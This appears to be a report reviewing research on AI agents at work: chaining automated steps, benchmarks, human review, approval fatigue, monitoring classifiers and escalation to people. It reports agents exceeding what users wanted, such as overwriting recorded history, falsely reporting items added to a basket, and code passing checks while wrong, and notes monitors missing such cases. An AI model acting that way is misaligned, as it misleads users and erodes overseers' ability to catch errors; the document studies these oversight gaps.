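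The same reasoning applies to a whole process. In another of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the agent can chain them and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. Counting the steps that AI could do would give both processes the same score, because their steps are identical.

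Demirer and colleagues therefore propose a *fragmentation index*, which measures how scattered the suitable steps are. When every check takes one unit of time and every manual step takes at least one, the index is

FI = Σ(1 − qᵢ) × min(mᵢ, 1/qᵢ) + Σqᵢ − Σqᵢ₋₁qᵢ

The first two sums don't depend on the order of the steps. The last adds up the products of neighbouring steps' success rates. It is largest when reliable steps are next to each other, which lowers the index. The paper proves that under these conditions the index always lies between a quarter of the lowest possible cost and five quarters of it. That range is too wide for budgeting, but the index can still distinguish a very scattered process from a compact one. A company can also calculate the lowest-cost arrangement exactly. The number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps, but a program can find the best one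 by working through the steps one at a time, reusing the best arrangement of the earlier steps.

### When better AI changes little

In the simplified invoice example, an AI that succeeds at 20% or 45% of steps is useless because the clerk is quicker by hand in both cases. Someone who measured only the company's output would conclude that the improvement from 20% to 45% had achieved nothing.

Demirer and colleagues model each step's success rate as q = α^d, where α is the general quality of the AI and d is the difficulty of the step. In a process with one easy step (d = 1) and one hard step (d = 11), the company uses no AI while α is below 0.5, and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it gives the AI only the easy step, and the total falls gradually to a little over 10 minutes. Above 0.92, it chains both steps, and the total falls to 4 minutes as α approaches 1. The improvement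 from 0.92 to 1 therefore saves more time than the improvement from 0.5 to 0.92, but only if the company changes the workflow to chain the steps.

Demirer and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the productivity J-curve. It explains the flat part well but not the dip that McElheran and colleagues measured in factories, because in this theory a company that arranges its work optimally never does worse when AI improves. The early losses must have another cause, such as older plants abandoning management practices.

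### Handovers between people

So far one person does everything that the AI doesn't. Over a longer period a company can also redraw jobs, and then it has to weigh wages against handovers. Demirer and colleagues assume that a job's wage rises with the skills it requires, so the cost of a job is

(sum of the skills its tasks need) × (time for its tasks + time to hand the work over)

A broad job is expensive because the employer pays for every skill all the time, even those not in use. For example, a professor who wipes the board is paid a professor's wage to do it. A narrow job needs less skill, but the work has to change hands, and whoever receives it must find out what has been done and why. The professor wipes the board because fetching someone on a lower wage mid-lecture would cost more.

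The timing of handovers matters as well as their number. A finished design is easier to hand over than a half-finished analysis. In an example with three tasks, giving each task to its own specialist would be cheapest if handovers took no time. If the handover after the first task is slow, it is slightly cheaper for one person to do the first two tasks.

AI favours broad jobs by reducing the skill they need, but it can also favour narrow ones by summarising the state of the work for the next person. Demirer and colleagues decline to predict which effect will be stronger. Their measure of handover cost also includes only time and wages. The conflict-of-interest agent would have looked fine by this measure, but the law firm shelved it because the staff who received the complicated cases did not want them.

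### Three tests against real work

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI can do, which it actually does, and in what order people do them. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Earlier researchers had judged which of these tasks a language model could speed up substantially, and Anthropic had matched millions of Claude conversations to the tasks. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the team used an AI model to generate a plausible order.

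They also used a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), with 13,482 steps in 525 groups. Practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. The catalogue has no data on AI, so they gave each step the ratings of the most similar O*NET task. Only 4% of the steps were marked as done by AI, compared with 13% in O*NET.

If chaining saves money, we would expect the steps that AI does to be next to each other. They are adjacent more often than they would be by chance, but the runs are short. They averaged 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the APQC catalogue, so most "chains" are a single step.

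A step should also be more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. In the O*NET data, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also did an adjacent one. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons limited to related occupations or to tasks of the same type. In those comparisons, AI use on tasks two places away made no difference. The APQC data were too sparse for this test.

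Finally, one would expect less AI use where the suitable steps are scattered, even if there are just as many of them. In the APQC catalogue, a process that was one standard deviation more fragmented had a share of AI-executed steps 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O*NET there was no detectable effect. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the order of steps in O*NET being a guess. That is reasonable, but the APQC catalogue has weaker data on AI use, so one could as easily trust its result less.

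The paper acknowledges that these are associations. A record that people use Claude for two neighbouring tasks doesn't establish that anyone stopped checking between them, which is the theory's central claim. People may use Claude for both because the tasks are alike in ways that the categories miss.

### Whole jobs

The longest possible chain is an entire job, where the agent does every step and the client sees only the finished work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often this succeeds. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, in fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

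When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. By the chain formula, a client who reran the agent until it succeeded would have to judge 40 attempts on average at 2.5%, and two or three at 41.3%. The true numbers are probably higher, because an agent that fails a project once is likely to fail it again.

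The index doesn't support giving agents the short tasks first as a general rule, though companies often start that way. In July, agents' success rate did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Agents failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

The projects come with a clear brief and all their files, which most office work does not. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tried agents on its own routine work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the agent has to find the context for itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried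 to automate Epoch*, found that the best models met about two-thirds of the standards Epoch sets for human work, which can still leave a lot for a colleague to do. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none reached the level expected of an employee.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

For many steps, the time a check takes matters more than how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a ten-second automatic test replaced the ten-minute check on the invoice, and the agent succeeded at only one step in ten. Testing after every step would take five minutes in total, compared with an hour to do the work by hand. With tests that quick, even an unreliable agent is worth using, and there is no need to chain steps together to save checking time.

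Software comes closest to this. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and Claude did most of the work in 11 days while he supervised. Willison (2026), a developer whose notes on the project quote Sumner at length, points out that Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript. The same tests could therefore be used to check both the old and new versions. Sumner hadn't expected the experiment to work, but within days most of the tests passed.

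Sumner still spent most of the 11 days checking the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he had Claude change the procedure the agents were following. He could hardly have read every line, since the change added about a million. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code ran on the new version from 17 June, and Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) later found the version number of a not yet released Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the account. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and had good reason to want the project to succeed. The more important limitation is that few organisations have a test suite like Bun's, which existed before the agents started and did not depend on the agents' own judgement of their work.

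Decompilation has an even better check. Hobbyists reconstruct a video game's source code from the finished program, and they can then compile the new code and automatically compare the result with the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) gives this as the reason the work suits AI agents. Volunteer teams used to need years for a single game.

Most work has no original to compare it with. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human one, at about 3%. For newer models, the judge passed far more projects than people did, 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a company could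 use such a judge to choose between two agents, but not to accept their work. The result also suggests that a company should retest its automatic checks whenever it changes the underlying model.

One project shows why judging was so hard. The client wanted a bathroom redesign with realistic pictures made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge had to open the model in professional software, which today's agents do poorly. A busy client might well have approved the picture too, and discovered the problem when the builder asked for measurements.

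Some mistakes take much longer to appear. A badly drafted contract can look fine for years, until there is a dispute. When an agent hands over such work, a reviewer can check the sources, arithmetic and form, but can only give an opinion on the result. Putting such a step in the middle of a long chain makes little sense, even if the agent rarely seems to fail at it, because the company's estimate of the failure rate is based on checks that couldn't detect these failures. The reviewer also can no longer rely on a list of typical AI mistakes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the best models' remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

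### Does the person improve the result?

Older experiments give some reason to doubt that a person's check always helps, as it does in Demirer and colleagues' theory, where the only question is whether the check is worth the time. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, and there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI, but tended to make the result worse than the AI's alone when the AI was better.

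Those experiments predate today's agents, and hardly any of them divided the work into steps in advance, so they don't settle where to put a check in a chain. But the pattern in their results is a problem for the usual plan of having a person approve whatever the agent decides. As agents improve, there will be more decisions that a person with the same information makes worse. A clerk checking an invoice can get more information than the agent had by ringing the supplier, but not by rereading the invoice.

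## Can people catch agents' mistakes and keep up with their output?

A person who checks an agent's work protects the organisation only if they notice mistakes and have time to review the work properly. Most of the evidence on both points comes from programming, where software logs each approval and researchers can check whether the code is correct.

### Clicking "approve"

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. But the high approval rate doesn't prove that users stopped paying attention, because if one request in a hundred is dangerous, an attentive user will still approve 99% of all requests. A better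 measure of oversight is the share of dangerous requests that users approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which puts the approval rate at 97%, describes a trial that measured this. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command took the place of one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.)

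Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone.

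Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not why testers failed to refuse about five out of six dangerous commands early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may never have meant to read them.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, probably played a part too. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, a blog post about the trial, cites a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to raise an alert, people relying on it missed 41% of the problems, while people without the aid missed 3%.

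The testers in the trial were probably less careful than people working on their own company's systems, because they had no project of their own to lose, although knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agents run for longer. The 89% means little without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. Anthropic reports such a rate for an earlier version of auto mode, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions.

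That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's recorded history. Careful users have an advantage here because they know what they meant. Anthropic concedes that people who review every action carefully may be worse off with auto mode, and it still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

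Data from real use are consistent with the trial. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Even before auto mode became the default in August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

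Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. The higher rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they review them well. There are usually many acceptable ways to do a job, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another. It is unknown whether users would catch a bad plan, because the trial planted dangerous commands but no dangerous plans.

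### How people review finished work

Reviewing a finished piece of work takes longer than approving a command, and experienced people have developed shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers worked. Before an agent started, these developers limited what it could touch, drafted a plan with it and broke large jobs into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because the pieces were so small. They talked most about reviewing the output afterwards.

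One developer read and approved every line because colleagues on a larger system relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. This is slow, and each correction makes it slower, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others and the developer then has to read everything again. Most of the shortcuts Dhanorkar and colleagues describe avoid this reading. Developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the output for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

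Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and people probably couldn't review large amounts of code without some of them. The interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through, but later experiments have tested two of the shortcuts.

### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's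 price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The agent's log listed every step, but participants found it long and repetitive. One participant asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries, read in the log that the agent had put all three in the basket, and believed it, although the basket contained only two items.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist that set out what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist, which also took the longest. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often said that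 the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a step such as looking up a price is sensible even when the agent finds the wrong price.

The researchers then built an interface around the checklist, linking each item to the relevant screenshots and text, and tested it against the original with 12 new people.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
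|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy improved by two judgements out of 48. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the reported averages imply that the whole gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. They also became more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

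With so few participants, the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain, but the effect has a plausible explanation. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand, based on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it. A company that asks an agent to attach evidence to its work could easily create the same problem, since the agent that made the mistake would also choose the evidence.

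Anthropic's engineers designed their classifier so that it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. When they also gave it the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, it became worse at detecting agents that overstepped. Human reviewers usually get the explanation first. Organisations could easily test whether reviewers would catch more mistakes if they examined the output before reading the explanation.

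### Passing the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people rely on automatic checks. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but still passed the checks. The instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a manager can't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

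In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants checked the work beyond the compulsory check. But in 23 attempts the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the balance should then be zero, while testing a cancelled charge was sensible but would not expose it. In 35 attempts, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise the defect.

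Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of that difference is the time the fix itself took. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company's heaviest users of agents may not be its best reviewers.

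Seeing a failure seems to make people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the difference could be partly luck. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results, though practice may account for some of the gain. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people were no more likely to make additional checks in the second half, but their checks were better targeted.

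These percentages don't measure how often people catch agents' mistakes in general. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and the researchers chose the defects. The tasks were also short exercises with nothing at stake, as one participant noted.

*Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study cited in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, followed ordinary work instead. In more than 11,000 code reviews involving AI agents, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points with longer use, and the number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Reviewers could have been losing attention, but the same changes could appear if the agents had improved or people had learned which jobs to give them. Telling these explanations apart requires a count of missed errors, as it does with Claude Code's permission requests.

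### More output than anyone can read

The reviewers discussed so far often missed errors even though they had enough time, but reviewers at Anthropic no longer have enough. Wilmers and colleagues studied the company's workforce using employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and 17 in-depth interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. By August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. This ratio excludes agents that run entirely on their own.

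Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. The study also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the figures by department.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output |
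|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of the week would get through about 40% of it. Nobody needs to read everything, since much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that stops mattering once the result is right. But 250 words a minute is a pace for easy prose, and checking a contract or a program takes longer. The finance figure is perhaps the most informative for other organisations, because the reading alone would take more than a normal working week, and comparing invoices with orders would add to that.

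The waiting time is harder to interpret. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost the company very little, while an interrupted employee loses their train of thought. The agents are also bad at judging when to interrupt. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with a paper from more than twenty years ago, in which Klein and colleagues argued that an automated agent needs a model of what the people around it are doing and trying to achieve.

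Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools to monitor agents or setting up one agent to sort other agents' requests. Meta-work's share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee's time in meetings also grew by 20% over a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of this to the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

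It isn't clear whether the quality of the work has suffered. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Engineers deleted or reversed agents' code about as often as human-written code. This is reassuring about the errors that somebody noticed, but the measure misses defects that nobody found, because that code stays in the program. The researchers also acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random.

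### When the output comes from outside

Anthropic can slow its own agents down, but an institution that receives other people's AI output has less control. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, relies on moderators to screen submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv announced a limit of two papers a month per submitter, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin, narrow papers.

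Submissions to the preprint server rose to 42,152 in October despite its cap on papers per author, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). The total might have been higher without the cap, so the rise doesn't prove that it failed. But a limit per person doesn't stop growth in the number of people who each submit one or two papers. It also restricts a careful researcher with three good papers more than a careless one with two bad ones.

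Security teams have a similar but more dangerous backlog. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase from 2025 to AI, which is good at finding flaws. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and make sure the fix breaks nothing else.

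Large companies can keep up to some extent. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Elsewhere the backlog is long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed, although some reports were presumably recent and some fixes may be missing from the ledger.

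An unrepaired flaw that has been reported is worse than an unscreened paper, because attackers may find the flaw too. But attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and that share has barely changed during the surge. If maintainers could predict which ones attackers would exploit, most of the backlog could wait.

### A hundred items and six hours

Review capacity is the amount of output that an organisation's people can check properly in a given time. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for checking, and a proper check takes ten minutes. She can check 36 items a day. If the agents produce 100 a day, she can leave 64 unchecked, give each item only 3.6 minutes, or let the other 64 wait. If they wait, the queue grows by 320 items in a five-day week, which is nearly nine days' work for her. The company would need three reviewers to keep up, and six if it doubled the agents'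 output. Increasing the output is far easier than finding three more people who know the work, which may be why having too much output to review was the most common obstacle in The Decoder's tally of those that Anthropic's customers described.

The reviewer's best approach depends on how well she can check the work in the time available. In a hypothetical example, five of every 100 items contain an error, and a ten-minute check finds 90% of the errors.

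| How she spends the six hours | Errors found | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes each on 36 random items | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 3.6 minutes each on all 100, finding three errors in ten | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Ten minutes each on the 36 riskiest items, which contain four of the five errors | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Ten minutes each on 36 items, because the agents produce no more | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Hurrying through all 100 items catches more errors than carefully checking a random 36 only if the quick check finds more than about 32% of errors. That is fairly easy for obvious slips, but may well be out of reach for silent defects like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Skimming also has a drawback that the table leaves out. The records will show that a person checked all 100 items, so nobody using the items later will know which ones to doubt.

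Choosing the riskiest items works much better in this example, but only on the assumption that someone can identify them. If the risk score is unrelated to actual risk, choosing the 36 highest-scoring items is no better than choosing 36 at random.

### Ways to use people's attention better

Reviewing actions by risk has the strongest evidence behind it, at least for software. Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent read files freely and edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those edits. Other actions go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them by a narrow rule. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code resumes asking the user. The 1,053-tester trial is good evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people who approve them one at a time.

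The trial did not test the other half of the idea, that people will pay attention once they see only the few requests that matter. The testers' poor performance early in their sessions gives some reason to doubt it. A rare request may need to look different from a routine one, or go to someone who understands it.

Organisations outside software will also have to decide what counts as risky. Potential harm is often easy to estimate, since a payment of $50,000 can do more damage than one of $50. The chance of an error is harder to estimate, because work with a hidden defect looks like good work. Sorting work by potential harm alone is still useful, but somebody who learns the threshold can stay just below it, as buyers do when they split orders to avoid an approval limit.

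The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which is another reason to retest automated checks with each new model.

Having people approve plans instead of single actions uses their time well, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that they take it seriously. Reviewing a plan can catch a misunderstanding before the agent starts work, but not a mistake in carrying out a good plan, such as an invented aquarium price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues which found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Developers who treat the plan as a record of the work may even check less because they helped to write it. None of these studies measured whether approving plans reduces errors in the finished work.

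In a direct test of attaching evidence to each item, people caught errors faster but didn't catch more of them. The test was tiny, so a better design might still help. Participants liked the list of assumptions, and a few used it to find errors. Listing what the agent looked for and couldn't find seems especially promising, because it points the reviewer to a gap in the work. Evidence from outside the agent, such as the supplier's delivery record, should also be safer than the agent's own summary.

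Auditors use random sampling, but none of these studies tried it on agents. It is mainly useful for measuring the error rate, because most errors in the unsampled items still get through. One day's sample gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewer checks 36 random items perfectly and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 8%. After a week of 180 items with no errors, the upper limit falls to about 1.7%. Sampling also covers items with low risk scores, so it is one of the few ways to discover that the scores are wrong. A company could reasonably have the reviewer spend most of the day on risky items and an hour on random ones.

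Limiting output is the only option in the table that leaves almost no errors, but it gives up 64 items a day that the agents could have produced. That loss is too great for some work, but it doesn't matter if the items are presentations that nobody asked for. ArXiv's experience is the closest thing to a test, but arXiv limited outsiders, whereas a company can limit its own agents, for example by stopping them from starting new work while more than a day's worth is waiting for review. Manufacturers have long limited half-finished stock in a similar way. Limiting output only works for items that can wait, so it doesn't suit cases that a person must take over from a failing agent while the customer is on the line.

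Companies may also be able to make reviewers more alert by planting known errors in their queue and later telling them which ones they missed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did better just after a visible failure and after seeing their own results, though the effect of a single failure seemed to fade after one correct task. None of these studies tested planting errors as a regular practice. Even if it made nobody more careful, it would show a company what share of the planted errors its reviewers catch. An accounts office could add a few faulty invoices to each week's queue, as long as someone made sure they weren't paid.

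## What happens when an agent hands a failing case to a person?

Escalation is the transfer of a case from an agent to a person because the agent is failing or lacks authority. When this happens halfway through a conversation, the person has to take over while the customer waits, whereas a reviewer who finds a mistake in finished work can usually send it back. Companies often rely on escalation to make an imperfect agent acceptable, which assumes that the person can still rescue the case.

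*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of that assumption. It analyses a randomised field experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its online marketplace in China. The agent was therefore much weaker than current ones, and fewer customers today would presumably ask for something beyond an agent's abilities. How hard it is for a person to take over from an agent that has already annoyed the customer depends less on the model.

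### The experiment at Taobao

Taobao's customer service workers were remote gig workers who typically handled about three chats at once. Before the experiment, a rule-based chatbot sorted the enquiries and passed those it couldn't resolve to a worker, who followed standard procedures set out as decision trees.

In the redesigned process, Alibaba divided the chats that got past the chatbot into two groups. Those about standard issues, less than 10% of the total, went to an agent built on a language model. It identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and offered a solution from the same standard procedures. Workers handled all the other chats, as before. A designated worker remained responsible for completing each of the agent's chats, and could watch it on a separate screen and take it over at any time.

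Workers couldn't watch everything, so Alibaba added two monitoring algorithms. One looked for wording that suggested frustration or other negative emotions. The other tracked whether the customer's request had moved outside the issues the agent could handle. When either algorithm detected a high risk of failure, it transferred the chat to the worker, who had to finish it.

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to the new process, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats from the two weeks before the agent launched and the 17 days after.

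Pay rules also differed between the two groups of chats. For chats that always needed a person, workers earned a rate per chat multiplied by a quality bonus. For standard issues, pay depended only on the number of chats, whether or not the agent handled them, so a worker who spent ten minutes rescuing one of the agent's chats earned no more than one who let the agent finish it.

Chats given to the agent became 16.8% shorter on average, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. Chats that the same workers handled without the agent became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to attention, because workers with fewer conversations to handle switched away from these chats less often. The differences in attention were small, with workers spending about six seconds less away from each chat.

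Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2% and ratings did not change detectably. The small gain applied to about 94% of chats and the large loss to about 6%. If Alibaba gave the agent more work and both effects stayed the same size, they would cancel out once the agent's share reached about 18%. The effects would probably change, since handing over more chats would also free more of the workers' attention. Even so, a company that tries an agent on a small share of its work shouldn't assume the overall result will hold for a larger share.

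It is less clear whether customers' problems were solved. Alibaba tracks how often customers contact it again about the same issue within seven days, which happened after 43% of all chats. In the main analysis, the agent had no detectable effect on this rate. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 percentage points in repeat contacts for the agent's chats.

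### Four ways a chat could end

To find out which chats had lowered the ratings, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by whether a person took over and why. They matched each with a similar chat that a worker in the control group had handled from start to finish.

| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration as reported | Duration converted | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
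| Algorithm escalated it for a technical reason | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Algorithm escalated it for an emotional reason | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | −0.928 | +6 points |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Agent finished it | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.858 | No detectable change |

(The table has two columns for duration because the paper presents changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages. This is close enough for small changes but not for large ones, so the agent's unescalated chats took about half as long as a person's, not about a third.)

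In technical escalations, where a worker took over because the request went beyond what the agent could do, customers ended up about as satisfied as if they had dealt with a person throughout. These chats took longer. The agent may still have saved some of the worker's time by handling part of the conversation, but the duration figures don't measure that.

Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. An example chat in the paper shows how frustration can build up. A customer who had paid 653 was refunded only 598 and asked why. The agent apologised. When the customer sent a screenshot of the refund, the agent followed its procedure and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over after three exchanges, asked the customer to confirm the order number, and found that the refund request had left out a service fee. The worker refunded the rest, and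 the customer was delighted. If the agent had repeated its answer a few more times before the takeover, the customer might have been less polite.

The most surprising drop in ratings is in the last row of the table. These chats set off neither alarm, no worker stepped in, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, yet ratings fell almost as much as in the emotional escalations. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated. Some may also have been frustrated without using words that the algorithm recognised.

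Unescalated chats were so common that they account for roughly two-thirds of the total loss in ratings, if each loss is weighted by its share of chats. Emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. Perfect handovers would therefore have recovered less than half of Alibaba's loss, and a manager who examined only the escalated chats would have missed most of it.

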